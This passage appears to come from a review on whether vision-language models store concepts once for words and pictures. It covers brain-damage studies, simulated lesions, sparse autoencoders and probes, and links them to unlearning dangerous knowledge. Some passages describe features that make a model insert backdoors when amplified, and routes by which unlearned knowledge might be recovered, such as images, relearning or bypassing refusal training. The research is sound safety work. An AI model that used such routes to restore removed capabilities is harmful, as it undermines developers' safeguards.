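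Studies of healthy brains avoid the problem of spreading damage. Murphy and colleagues scanned 19 volunteers as they heard or read words for sounds, such as "loud", and words for appearances, such as "shiny". They trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of meaning using brain activity during spoken words, then tested it on written words, and also did the reverse. It succeeded with activity from the underside of the anterior temporal lobe, so activity there carried information about meaning that did not depend on whether people heard or read the word. Higher up in the lobe, activity reflected whether the word was spoken or written. The experiment used no pictures, and it distinguished two groups of eight words each, not individual concepts.

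In *A structural connectivity convergence zone in the ventral and anterior temporal lobes*, Bajada, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues (2019) mapped the wiring of the temporal lobe in 24 healthy people. They found that the underside of the lobe's front part had the connections most similar, on average, to those of the rest of the lobe. A hub would need roughly this kind of wiring. But they looked for a meeting point only within the temporal lobe, and wiring that would let a region combine information doesn't prove that the region stores concepts.

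### What patients can and cannot establish

The evidence from patients is stronger against fully separate stores than for a single one. If people had one body of knowledge for pictures and another for words, there would be no obvious reason for patients with semantic dementia to fail on the same items in both, beyond what familiarity explains. Cases that once seemed to require two stores, such as optic aphasia, mostly look like trouble reaching one store by one route. Of the three hypotheses about VLMs, a shared store with separate routes best fits the human evidence. T.O.B. and the differences between left and right remain the main reasons for doubt. A graded hub can account for the left-right differences, but only by giving up some of the simplicity that made the theory attractive.

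Studying patients with brain damage cannot settle whether the shared part stores concepts or is a junction that all information about them must pass through, because damage to either would produce much the same symptoms. This difference matters when removing dangerous knowledge from a model, because blocking a junction leaves the knowledge in place, and further training or a different kind of prompt might recover it.

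No disease reproduces an unlearning experiment. A transfer ratio requires scores from before the damage, but patients usually come to a clinic only after their knowledge has begun to fail. It also requires damage done through one modality, but semantic dementia destroys tissue regardless of how the person learned the knowledge stored there. Two stores close together would therefore decline at about the same rate as a single store.

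Even firm proof of a hub in the brain would not settle how VLMs store concepts. Children see dogs and hear the word "dog" in the same years, while many VLMs are trained on images only after their language model has been trained on text. The studies also had patients identify ducks, forks and famous faces, and none tested the sort of technical procedure a developer would want to remove. In computer models of these disorders, researchers can at least damage a hub whose location they already know.

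## Simulated damage in networks with and without a shared hub

Researchers can test a simulated network before damaging it, and they can build a version without a hub for comparison. These networks are tiny compared with a VLM (one learned just 16 concepts), so they are better for testing an argument than for predicting how a real model will behave.

### A network with one hub

In *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (2004), Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues built such a network three years before the usual statement of the hub-and-spoke theory. The network consists of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies the activity arriving through each connection by that connection's weight, adds the results, and converts the total into an activity level between 0 and 1.

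The units form three layers. In the visual layer, each unit stands for something a person could see, such as limbs or a round shape. In the verbal layer, each unit stands for a name or a statement, such as "can fly" or "lives in Africa". The semantic layer between them is the hub. Its units have no assigned meaning, and every connection starts or ends there, so a picture can bring up a name only through the hub.

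Rogers and colleagues trained the network on 48 invented objects, eight each of birds, mammals, fruits, vehicles, household objects and tools. They based the features on lists of properties and drawings collected from volunteers, so animals shared many features with one another and man-made objects shared few. In each training trial, the program switched on one kind of input (a name, a description or a picture) and let the activity spread. It then removed the input, let the activity circulate a little longer, compared the visual and verbal units with their correct values, and adjusted all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network therefore had to produce a canary's name and description from its picture, and its appearance from its name. After 400 passes through the training data, every visual and verbal unit came within 0.05 of its correct value, whichever kind of input the network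 received.

To imitate semantic dementia, Rogers and colleagues deleted some of the network's connections at random. They compared the damaged network's naming errors with those of 15 patients, whom they had tested in 57 sessions and grouped by accuracy. Deleting 10%, 20%, 25% and 35% of the connections gave the closest matches to the four groups. As accuracy fell, the patients and the network more often gave no name. Names that were correct but too general, such as "animal" for a dog, also became more common. Names of related things, such as "horse" for a zebra, became more common at first and then rarer. Names from an unrelated category were rare throughout.

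### Why details go first and neighbours fail together

After training, each object has its own pattern of activity across the semantic layer, and similar objects have similar patterns. We can picture these patterns as points in a space, with the zebra close to the horse and both inside a large region of animals. The network activates "has eyes" almost anywhere in that region, but it activates "zebra" only very near the zebra's point. Deleting connections shifts the pattern that a picture produces. A small shift is enough to lose the name, but only a very large one would move the pattern out of the animal region.

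Similar concepts fail together because activity flows in both directions between the hub and the visual and verbal layers. The hub's zebra pattern normally activates the units for stripes, and their feedback helps keep it distinct from the horse pattern. Once damage has shifted the zebra pattern too far to activate those units, the visual and verbal layers represent only the features that zebras and horses share. Feedback from these layers can then pull the hub into the horse pattern, and the network outputs "horse". Under heavier damage, all the animal patterns collapse into one general pattern that produces no specific name.

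The same process explains the duck with four legs. When Rogers and colleagues had the damaged network "draw" objects by activating visual features, it tended to leave out distinctive features and add ones that similar objects share. Three patients did the same. Unlike the patients, the network left out more features for man-made objects than for animals.

The best evidence for the model comes from a prediction about fruit. Fruits look more like small man-made objects than like animals, but people's descriptions of them form a separate group. The trained hub combined appearance and descriptions, and placed fruits in their own group, nearer to man-made objects than to animals. Damage should therefore make fruits seem man-made, even though patients usually keep broad distinctions best. The most impaired patients scored at or below chance when sorting pictures of fruit and vegetables into living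 and man-made things, but made almost no errors when sorting them into land animals, air creatures, and fruit and vegetables. The results with words were less clear, partly because few severely impaired patients took that test.

The damaged network also sorted pictures better than words, as the patients did, although both kinds of input used the same hub. A picture activates many feature units, and things that look alike tend to have similar patterns in the hub, so a damaged network can still get close to the right pattern. A name activates only one unit, and the names of similar things have no units in common. Rogers and colleagues cite McGuire and Plaut's *Systematicity and Specialization in Semantics* (1997) among the studies in which damage harmed arbitrary links like this more than systematic ones. This is one way that damage to a single store can affect words more than pictures, as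 Bozeat and colleagues argued.

These successes show that one hub is enough to produce the patients' errors, but not that a hub is necessary, because Rogers and colleagues built it into the model. The researchers also left open whether the model could account for patients like T.O.B., whose losses depended on both category and modality. They suggested that cutting the connections between the hub and one other layer might produce more selective losses, but did not simulate this.

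They expected that cutting the visual connections would also harm purely verbal tasks, because feedback from the visual layer helps keep the hub's pattern stable. But in a typical VLM with a separate vision encoder, damage to the encoder cannot affect the answer to a text-only question, because the model doesn't use the encoder to process text.

### A worked example

An invented network, small enough to check by hand, shows why the location of the damage matters. Its two inputs are a typed word and a photograph, and its hidden layer has five units. Both inputs feed two "plant" units and one "foxglove" unit. The fourth unit responds only to the typed word "foxglove", and the fifth only to a photograph of a foxglove.

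| Input | Plant unit 1 | Plant unit 2 | Shared foxglove unit | Word-only unit | Picture-only unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxglove, typed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Foxglove, photograph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Daisy, typed or photograph | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hammer, typed or photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network outputs "it is a plant" if the two plant units add up to more than 0.5, and "it affects the heart" if the other three units add up to more than 1.5. Before any damage, both totals for foxglove are 2, whether the question is typed or pictured. The next table gives the totals after one unit is removed.

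| Unit removed | "Plant", typed | "Plant", photograph | "Heart", typed | "Heart", photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plant unit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared foxglove unit | 2 | 2 | 1 (fails) | 1 (fails) |
| Word-only unit | 2 | 2 | 1 (fails) | 2 |
| Picture-only unit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 (fails) |

Removing the shared foxglove unit destroys the specific fact for both inputs, while removing the word-only unit affects only typed questions. The general fact survives the loss of any single unit because two units carry it. Without the foxglove unit, the remaining shared units respond to a foxglove and a daisy in exactly the same way, much as damage to the hub led to a zebra being treated as a horse.

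The last two rows of the table form a double dissociation between words and pictures. It arises in a network with one shared foxglove unit because each input also needs its own unit.

### Specialisation by degrees

In the worked example, every unit has a fixed role. Plaut (2002), in *Graded modality-specific specialisation in semantics*, showed that a gradual division between modalities can instead develop during training. Plaut's network has one semantic system that links several kinds of input and output. Its units have positions in space, and the training favours short connections. Semantic units near the visual input therefore come to deal mostly with vision, and those near the speech output mostly with names. Units in between serve both, so there is no clear boundary between separate stores.

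Plaut used the network to explain optic aphasia. Damaging the connections between vision and the semantic units near speech impaired naming objects by sight much more than naming them by touch or miming their use. Miming was less impaired partly because it is more systematic than naming, since an object's shape suggests how to handle it but not what it is called.

Plaut's model doesn't rule out another single-store explanation. The cognitive neuroscientist Martha Farah suggested in 1990 that optic aphasia might come from mild damage to two routes, one from vision to meaning and the other from meaning to names. A person could then manage tasks that use either route alone but fail when a task needs both.

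A VLM's units have no positions in space, so the preference for short connections has no direct equivalent, but other pressures could have a similar effect. In Shukor and colleagues' experiments, models with divided layers developed modality-specific weights without any instruction to do so. If specialisation in VLMs is graded, the effects of unlearning with text should partly carry over to pictures, depending on how much each fact relies on the parts that serve both.

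### Which designs form a shared store

*Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition* (Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph, 2021) compared seven networks, some with hubs and some without. All had 60 hidden units, 3,132 adjustable connections and the same training data, which described 16 concepts by 12 features in each of three modalities. The features within one modality were a poor guide to how the concepts were related. Most of that information lay in how features from different modalities went together.

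In the simplest design, the parts for different modalities connected directly, much as Wernicke and Meynert had imagined. Other designs had a hub for each pair of modalities, one hub for all three, or both. Some placed the hub for all three a layer deeper, and some of these added a few shortcut connections from the outer layer to the deep hub.

Jackson and colleagues trained every network until all its outputs were close to correct, so the designs did not differ in accuracy. To compare the networks' internal organisation, they calculated how similar each pair of concepts was across all the features, and how similar the same pair was in the hidden layers. Each network's score was the correlation between these two sets of similarities, with 1 as a perfect match.

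In the first round, the networks had to produce all of a concept's features from one modality. In the second, a task signal specified which modality to answer in, so no single trial presented the whole concept. VLM training is more like the second round, since a caption gives only some of the facts about what is in the picture.

| Change in design | Effect on score, first round | Effect on score, second round |
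|---|---|---|
| From direct connections to a hub for each pair of modalities | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| From hubs for pairs to one hub for all three modalities | +0.16 | +0.22 |
| Placing the single hub a layer deeper | No clear effect | +0.14 |
| Adding hubs for pairs alongside the deep hub | –0.18 | –0.37 |
| Adding shortcuts to the deep hub | +0.03 | +0.14 |

The best design in both rounds had one deep hub with shortcuts. The fourth row is the most relevant to VLMs, because its network conta hub for all modalities but made poor use of it. *Controlled Semantic Cognition*, a later review, explains that a network with routes between pairs of modalities does not need the common hub for every task. The network with only direct connections learned fastest in both rounds. Training a model to answer correctly therefore does not ensure that it forms a shared store, and equal accuracy on words and pictures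 is not evidence that it has one.

The score somewhat favours hubs because it measures how well a network captures relations that mostly span modalities. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to get a shared store than about whether a system needs one. Jackson and colleagues also damaged only the best design, so we don't know how the networks without a hub would have failed.

According to Jackson and colleagues, networks find structure common to several modalities only if information from all of them passes through the same units and weights somewhere. VLMs that project images into the language model's input meet this condition in principle. But their layers are wide, and words and pictures could use largely different units within them, so determining whether they share units requires looking inside the model.

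### Damage to the store and damage to control

In their best design, Jackson and colleagues compared two kinds of damage. They either removed 10% to 35% of the connections to, from and within the hub, or added noise to the task signal. They chose the amounts so that both produced about the same number of errors.

Networks with either kind of damage omitted correct features equally often, but they produced different kinds of wrong features. Those with a damaged hub more often gave a wrong feature in the right modality, similar to a patient with semantic dementia calling a zebra a horse. Those with a noisy task signal more often gave features in a modality the task had not asked for. Jackson and colleagues compare this to semantic aphasia, in which a patient may say "acorn" when asked to name a squirrel. The type of error can therefore help distinguish a damaged store from damaged control in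 cases where the overall score doesn't.

The networks also formed better concepts when the task signal acted on the outer layers. Connecting it to the hub instead lowered the score by about 0.3. This suggests that keeping stored knowledge separate from the control of its use has advantages, and is a reason to expect that training could change how a model uses its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself.

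Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph (2018), in *Concepts, Control, and Context*, could also damage knowledge and control independently. Their network is somewhat closer to a language model. It has a buffer that keeps a trace of the preceding context, in addition to a hub, and they trained it to predict upcoming words. Its pattern for "bark" can therefore differ between a passage about dogs and one about trees.

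Their network also learned abstract words, which had no sensory features of their own in the training data. These words became indirectly associated with the features of concrete words that occurred near them. If something similar happens in VLMs, a procedure learned only from text could become linked to pictures of the equipment involved. A photograph of the equipment might then elicit the dangerous knowledge, but removing that knowledge using text would also be more likely to work for images.

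### From lesions to unlearning

The simulated lesions deleted connections at random, whereas unlearning targets particular answers. Rogers and colleagues repeated their naming lesions 100 times at each level of damage and averaged the results, so that the chance loss of an especially important connection would not distort them. Unlearning may selectively alter such connections, and a developer releases a single model, which could behave differently from the average.

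Suppose a developer uses gradient ascent on the typed question in the foxglove network and changes only the three weights leading to the "heart" answer, all of which start at 1. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity of the unit behind it. The shared foxglove unit and the word-only unit are active, so both their weights fall by the same amount, d. The picture-only unit is inactive, so its weight stays at 1. The total becomes 2 – 2d for the typed question and 2 – d for the photograph.

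When d reaches 0.3, the total is 1.4 for the typed question, which is below the threshold of 1.5, and 1.7 for the photograph, so the network can still recall the fact only from the photograph. When d reaches 0.6, the totals are 0.8 and 1.4, and the network can't recall the fact from either. The transfer ratio for this fact is therefore 0 or 1 depending on when training stops, even though the network's organisation is the same. Negative preference optimization makes smaller updates as an answer becomes less likely, so it might stop short of the point where gradient ascent would start to affect answers to photographs.

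Suppose the developer instead raises the threshold for the "heart" answer from 1.5 to 2.5. Both answers disappear, as they did when the shared unit was removed. But the hidden units and weights are intact, so lowering the threshold again restores the fact for both inputs. Gu and colleagues' refusal-trained model, which declined open questions but did well on multiple-choice ones, may have been in a similar state.

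In unlearning, as with the lesions, changing a part that only pictures use cannot affect answers to typed questions, and vice versa. If unlearning with text lowers scores on picture questions, it must have changed something that both kinds of question use. As the threshold example shows, that could be the output or a refusal mechanism instead of the stored concept.

The order in which knowledge disappears is less likely to carry over to unlearning. Random damage destroys details first because they depend on small regions of the hub, but a developer chooses which facts to target and can protect others with the retain set. Neighbouring concepts are still at risk because they share weights with the target. The fruit experiment suggests that these neighbours may be hard to identify from text alone, so a developer who protects only subjects with similar descriptions could miss others that look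 similar.

The difference between damaged hubs and damaged control is also only partly useful. Jackson and colleagues could tell the two kinds of damage apart by the wrong answers they produced, but both left out correct features equally often. A model that has learned to refuse mostly gives no answer, so there may be few wrong answers to examine. Retraining the model on some of the missing facts and testing it on the others is more informative. If a single threshold blocks a hundred facts, relearning ten of them could bring back the other ninety. However, some recovery is possible even after real damage, because relearning one fact can help restore others that share its weights.

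## Whether images and words for the same thing produce similar internal states

Researchers can record a model's internal states, the vectors it computes at each layer for each word or image patch, and compare those from a photograph with those from a typed name. If a photograph of a foxglove and the word "foxglove" led to unrelated states at every layer, the model could hardly be using one representation for both. A shared representation should produce similar states, but they can also arise without one.

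### Units that respond to words and pictures

In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported nerve cells in the human brain that responded to one person or subject in many forms. The best-known cell responded to photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described similar units in CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained the two encoders to give an image and its caption similar vectors. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, one unit responded to a picture of a spider, to Spider-Man in costume or drawn, and to the word "spider".

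However, the word "spider" was part of an image, so all of these inputs went through the image encoder. The unit shows that this encoder had learned to recognize written words and connect them with pictures of the things they name. Typed text cannot reach the same unit in CLIP, because the text encoder has its own weights. The finding still matters for removing dangerous knowledge, since a user can photograph a written question. OpenAI found that handwritten text in a photograph could mislead CLIP. Researchers also got it to classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating a unit that responded to both piggy banks and "$$$".

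Not every concept has its own unit. CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit. They suspected that the information was spread over many units, perhaps as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of values across many units. The more strongly a state contains that pattern, the more strongly the concept is present.

To find such directions, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the internal states of a larger one. It approximates each state x as

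x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the state. The constant b is the same for every state. Training reduces the approximation error while penalising active features, so only a few have a strength above zero at any time. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable concept.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that accepts images. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. They trained the autoencoders only on text, yet many features also responded to relevant images. This is better evidence than the spider unit because the model received text and images as separate kinds of input.

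One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to a photograph of it. Some features responded strongly to many images regardless of content, so to find those specific to the photograph, Templeton and colleagues removed every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Among the remaining features, the bridge feature ranked first. The next two responded to text about places in San Francisco and to the city's phone numbers. The photograph contains no phone numbers, so it seems to have activated associations that the model could have learned from text.

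#### Dangerous subjects

Some of the features responded to dangerous subjects in both text and images. One responded to security vulnerabilities in code and to images of people bypassing security measures. Another responded to discussions of backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system) and to images of hidden cameras, jewellery with a concealed USB drive, and advertisements for software that records keystrokes. When Templeton and colleagues set this feature to an artificially high value, the model wrote a backdoor into its code. When they set the vulnerability feature to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote code with a memory error.

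The same feature responded to pictures of hidden devices and, when turned up, affected what the model did with code. But the feature may represent only the general idea of secret access that the pictures and the code share. Recognising a hidden camera takes none of the programming knowledge needed to write a backdoor. The paper also describes a feature related to producing biological weapons, but illustrates it only with text.

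The method is also biased towards finding shared features. An autoencoder trained on text can learn only directions that occur in text, so it would miss any feature that the model uses only for pictures. The learned features left up to 35% of the variance in the states unexplained, so the model may have many more. Templeton and colleagues showed that when a feature was strongly active, its concept was usually present, but they had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds whenever its concept is present. The backdoor feature might respond to some pictures of hidden cameras and miss others.

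### The semantic hub test

Wu and colleagues proposed a more systematic comparison. They argue that the similarity of two states is hard to interpret by itself, so their test asks whether a photograph is more similar to its own caption than to an unrelated one:

sim(h(photograph), h(its caption)) > sim(h(photograph), h(unrelated caption))

Here h is the model's internal state at a given layer, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It equals the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths.

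An invented example shows what the test can detect. Suppose a state has only four numbers, which stand for foxglove, hammer, picture and text.

| Input | Foxglove | Hammer | Picture | Text | Similarity to the foxglove photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxglove, photograph | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Foxglove, caption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Hammer, photograph | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hammer, caption | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.0 |

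The foxglove photograph passes the test because its similarity is 0.2 to its own caption and 0 to the hammer caption. But it is far more similar to the hammer photograph than to its own caption. Since the test compares photographs only with captions, it can detect shared content even when modality accounts for most of the state. It does not measure how much of the state the two modalities share.

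Wu and colleagues ran 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes and their captions from the MS-COCO dataset through two models with 7 billion parameters, LLaVA and Chameleon. Meta trained Chameleon on text and images together from the start. At each layer, they calculated the average similarity of matching image-caption pairs and subtracted the average for mismatched pairs. Matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones in both models, although neither model's training directly rewarded this similarity.

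This test is fairly easy because a photograph of a kitchen and a caption about skiing differ in almost everything, so a model could pass with only a rough idea of the scene. Wu and colleagues used a stricter control for another kind of input, formal descriptions of sentence meaning. They swapped the names of people in the description, which changed the meaning but kept the same words. A similar test for images could compare a photograph of a foxglove with captions about other purple flowers.

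#### Reading words from image patches

The logit lens is a method for finding which token a model's internal state is closest to. At the last layer, a language model multiplies its state by a matrix with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, to score each possible next token. The logit lens does the same at earlier layers. Wu and colleagues gave LLaVA images of a single colour (red, green, blue or black) and applied the lens to each of the 2,304 patches. In the best of the middle layers, the closest token was the correct colour word for slightly more than 20% of patches. This is far more than chance, because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens.

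In this experiment, the question "What is the color in the image?" came before the image and might have moved the states of the patches towards colour words. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, found such effects in two other models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, using images of coloured shapes. An instruction to focus on colour strengthened the part of an object's state that represented its colour, and an instruction to focus on shape did the same for shape. A photograph's internal state therefore depends partly on the question, so there is no single state to compare with a word.

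Wu and colleagues also tested ordinary photographs. In both models, image patches were closer to the nouns in their own caption than to those in an unrelated one. When the researchers compared each patch with the label of the object it showed, LLaVA's patches were much closer to the correct label than to a random one. Chameleon's were closer in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is a little surprising, since Chameleon learned both modalities together, while LLaVA's developers added images to an existing language model. One possible reason is that LLaVA's connector has to translate pictures into vectors the language model can already use, while Chameleon's training doesn't require this.

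### Similar states in models that share nothing

Words and pictures can also produce similar internal states without a shared store. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) compared vision models trained only on images with language models trained only on text. The researchers gave photographs to the vision models and the matching captions to the language models. For each pair of models, they fitted a linear formula to predict one model's states from the other's, then tested it on photo-caption pairs left out of the fitting.

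The predictions were poor for the earliest layers of the vision models and best for the middle to late layers of both kinds of model. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees had little effect. Removing only the background made the predictions worse, and removing only the foreground objects made them even worse. Scrambling the words of the captions also made the formula less accurate at predicting language states from images. The match between the models therefore depended largely on what the photographs showed and what the captions meant.

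These models shared no weights. A developer could delete a language model entirely and the vision model would work as before, so the transfer ratio would be 0. Their states match because photographs and captions describe the same world, in which boats tend to appear with water and forks with plates. Removing a concept from one model would not remove it from the other, even though their states are similar.

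Wu and colleagues found similarity between states within one model without first fitting a formula, which is stronger evidence. But in LLaVA, training the connector has much the same effect as fitting a formula. In a 2022 experiment cited by He and colleagues, a single linear projection from a vision model was enough for a language model to describe images, with no change to either model. So similar states near the input of LLaVA's language model may show only that the connector works.

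In a VLM, unlike in separate models, two states at the same layer go through the same later weights, so the model will tend to treat them alike in whatever respects they are similar. In the four-number example, a later layer that uses the foxglove number would respond to both the foxglove photograph and the caption, while one that uses the picture number would respond to the photographs of the foxglove and the hammer. A similarity score cannot show which of these numbers the later layers use.

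He et al. also found that even the early layers of the language models predicted the late layers of the vision models fairly well, but the early layers of the vision models predicted the language models poorly. Pictures seem to need more processing than words before their content takes a comparable form. This fits the earlier proposal that information from an image arrives too late for a VLM to look up the facts, although the evidence comes from separate vision and language models.

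### Replacing a colour with a word

Researchers can test whether a model uses the similarity by changing an internal state and seeing whether the answer changes. Wu and colleagues showed Chameleon images containing two of the four colours. From a given layer onwards, they replaced the states of one colour's patches with the vector for a new colour word minus the vector for the old one. They asked the model which two colours were in the image, and counted a success only if it named both the new colour and the unchanged one. If the inserted word had simply made the model more likely to say "green" everywhere, the model should have got the other colour wrong too.

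The success rate depended on the layer where the replacement began, and peaked slightly above 80%. With only 48 cases, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Picking the best layer after seeing the results also makes the rate look somewhat higher than it would be in new cases.

The experiment shows that Chameleon can use a word's vector where it normally has a picture, but not that pictures normally produce such a vector. In the object-label test, Chameleon's image patches were hardly closer to the correct words than to random ones. The model may have processed the altered patches as text in the middle of an image and answered as it normally answers from text. Wu and colleagues respond to a similar objection, that the altered input is just half text and half image, by noting that Chameleon only processes full-size images and that the altered states kept their places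 after the marker that opens an image. These points make the objection less likely to be right but don't rule it out.

Naming a colour is also only recognition, while knowing how to carry out a dangerous procedure requires retrieving many facts in order. The 48 cases with four colours therefore provide very little evidence about whether pictures and text share such knowledge. Wu and colleagues tried harder questions, including which country's flag had the two colours, but Chameleon could not answer them even when its internal states were left unchanged.

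Their experiment with sound comes a little closer to testing stored knowledge. They played 1,000 recordings of animals to SALMONN, a model that accepts audio and text, and asked it whether each animal was a mammal. At one layer, they added the vector for another animal's name and subtracted the vector for the right one. The stronger the change, the more the model's answer shifted towards the correct answer for the new animal. Because the model had to answer "yes" or "no", it could not succeed by repeating the inserted word and needed a fact about the new animal. This suggests that word vectors inserted while the model processes sound can reach stored facts. However, whether an animal is a mammal is a very simple fact, and the test involved no images.

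There is better evidence that different languages produce similar states. Across 5,260 pairs, English and Chinese sentences with the same meaning had similar states, most clearly in the middle layers. The difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad" in English also changed the mood of Spanish and Chinese text about as effectively as the difference for the same words in those languages. But developers train a language model on many languages at once and often add pictures only later, so these results may not extend to images.

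### The modality gap

In CLIP and similar models, image vectors lie in one region of the space and text vectors in another, even though training rewards similarity between matching pairs. This separation is known as the modality gap. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, credit a 2022 paper by Liang and colleagues with describing it. Some researchers attribute the gap partly to information that only one modality contains, while others think the models have failed to align concepts that both contain.

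The picture and text numbers in the four-number example produce such a gap. The two foxglove inputs still have the same foxglove number, so subtracting the average photograph from every photograph and the average caption from every caption would make them identical. This kind of gap is compatible with a shared store. It would be a bigger problem for that idea if the model used different directions for foxglove in words and in pictures.

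Lee and colleagues tested this in CLIP and three similar models. They trained one sparse autoencoder on image vectors and another on text vectors, then looked for pairs of features that were active on matching photographs and captions. For baseball in CLIP, the activation strengths of the image and text features had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. For a policeman, the angle was 60 degrees. Pairs with higher correlations tended to have closer directions, but even pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more usually pointed in clearly different directions.

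The angle between the text and image features for a concept affects how much of it can be removed by erasing only one of them. Suppose a developer erases the text direction for baseball from an image vector. The two features have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so the image feature would keep √(1 − 0.58²) ≈ 0.81 of its length. Most of the picture's baseball signal would remain, even though the two features represent the same thing and are usually active together.

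This calculation applies to CLIP's final vectors, which Lee and colleagues measured. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, and LLaVA's connector changes the image vectors before the language model processes them. The angles inside the language model may therefore be larger or smaller.

#### Shared and separate features

Researchers have also trained a single autoencoder on both modalities to see whether one feature represents a concept in both. Often the same concept activates one feature for images and another for text, which researchers call modality split. Lee and colleagues show that this split depends partly on the autoencoder, so it doesn't by itself prove that the model stores the concept separately for each modality.

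If an autoencoder has enough features, it can reproduce its input most accurately by giving every direction its own feature. A concept with different image and text directions will therefore get two features. Some researchers add a reward for using the same feature in both modalities. If the reward is strong enough, the autoencoder replaces the two directions with one halfway between them. This loses a share (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared signal, where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, which comes to 21% for baseball.

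Lee and colleagues calculated that, for a single concept in isolation and one published form of the reward, the autoencoder switches from two features to one when the weight of the reward passes 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), or about 0.53 for baseball. A researcher who chose a weight of 0.5 would therefore report separate features for baseball, and one who chose 0.6 would report a shared feature, even though both studied the same model. This makes the number of shared features poor evidence about whether a model stores concepts once or per modality.

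An alternative is to train separate autoencoders for images and text, then match their features. In a test of finding the right caption for an image, the matched features ranked the correct caption first 16.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the best method that rewarded sharing during training. Without matching, the rate was 0.0%, because the two sets of features were numbered independently. Many concepts in CLIP therefore have related image and text features, but the matched features capture only part of what connects an image with its caption.

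*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses an autoencoder that breaks a vector down into features in steps. It scored each feature in CLIP and three related models from 0, for features active only on text, to 1, for those active only on images. The early steps mostly accounted for content specific to one modality, and later steps for content that both shared. A picture of a zebra and the words "a zebra in the savannah" might at first activate different features and later the same one. This resembles the four-number example, in which the foxglove numbers match once the picture and text numbers are removed.

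Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, studied the language model inside a full VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained one autoencoder on both image patches and text tokens, then scored how well the inputs that activated each feature belonged together. At layer 15, the score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. In images, a feature for a park bench might also respond to the surrounding grass.

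To improve this, Liao and colleagues grouped neighbouring image patches that the model's attention linked, and trained the autoencoder to use the same few features throughout each group. They applied this rule only to images, but the text inputs for each feature also became more coherent, and image and text features agreed somewhat more often. At layer 5, the share of features with the same meaning in both modalities rose by 4.3%. So some of the apparent disagreement between modalities came from the autoencoder's poor handling of images rather than from the VLM.

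Deciding whether a feature has the same meaning in both modalities is difficult. Liao and colleagues had one model describe the image regions that activated a feature, and another compare those descriptions with the text that activated it. This two-step procedure identified a concept for 98.8% of the features at layer 5, compared with only 66.4% when they asked a VLM to summarise the images directly. Estimates of how much the modalities share therefore also depend on how well the features are labelled.

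### What probes can and cannot show

Researchers who already know which concept they want can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's internal states. They train a cross-modal probe on one modality and test it on the other. For example, a researcher could train a probe to distinguish typed questions about a dangerous subject from harmless ones, then test it on photographs. If it still worked, the internal states for text and images would share something related to the subject. Templeton and colleagues similarly found their backdoor feature with text and then saw it respond to images, though they did not train it to detect backdoors.

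But a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. For example, the small foxglove network described earlier could have an extra unit that is active for every foxglove, typed or pictured, but has no connection to the output. A probe trained on that unit with typed questions would recognise foxgloves in photographs perfectly, even though removing the unit would not change any of the network's answers.

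A probe can also succeed by detecting something broader than its designer intended. In the same network, a probe trained to tell "foxglove" from "hammer" could rely on the two plant units. It would work equally well on photographs, but it would also label daisies as foxgloves. A probe for chemical weapons might likewise detect laboratory equipment or a threatening tone. The harmless examples therefore need to be close matches for the dangerous ones, such as photographs of similar equipment in ordinary use.

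A probe's failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because of the modality gap. In the four-number example, every caption has a 2 in the text column, so a probe trained only on captions can have a threshold for detecting foxglove that depends on that 2. Photographs have a 0 in that column, so the probe may misclassify them even though the foxglove number is the same.

Song and colleagues tested whether a VLM marks the objects in an image that a question is about. They trained probes to tell relevant objects from irrelevant ones for questions such as "How many shapes are red in the image?" In Qwen2.5-VL, the probes' accuracy was near chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late layers. Accuracy stayed near chance in every layer when the text did not ask about any of the objects, so the probes were not simply detecting an object's colour or shape.

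They then calculated the average difference between an object's state when it was relevant and when it was not, and added that difference to the states of other objects. In an image with one green shape, adding the difference to a blue cross's state could make the model count two green shapes. This worked in about 60% of counting cases and nearly always for questions about whether an object was present or where it was. Random changes of the same size did worse. The difference also worked on photographs, although they had calculated it from simple drawings.

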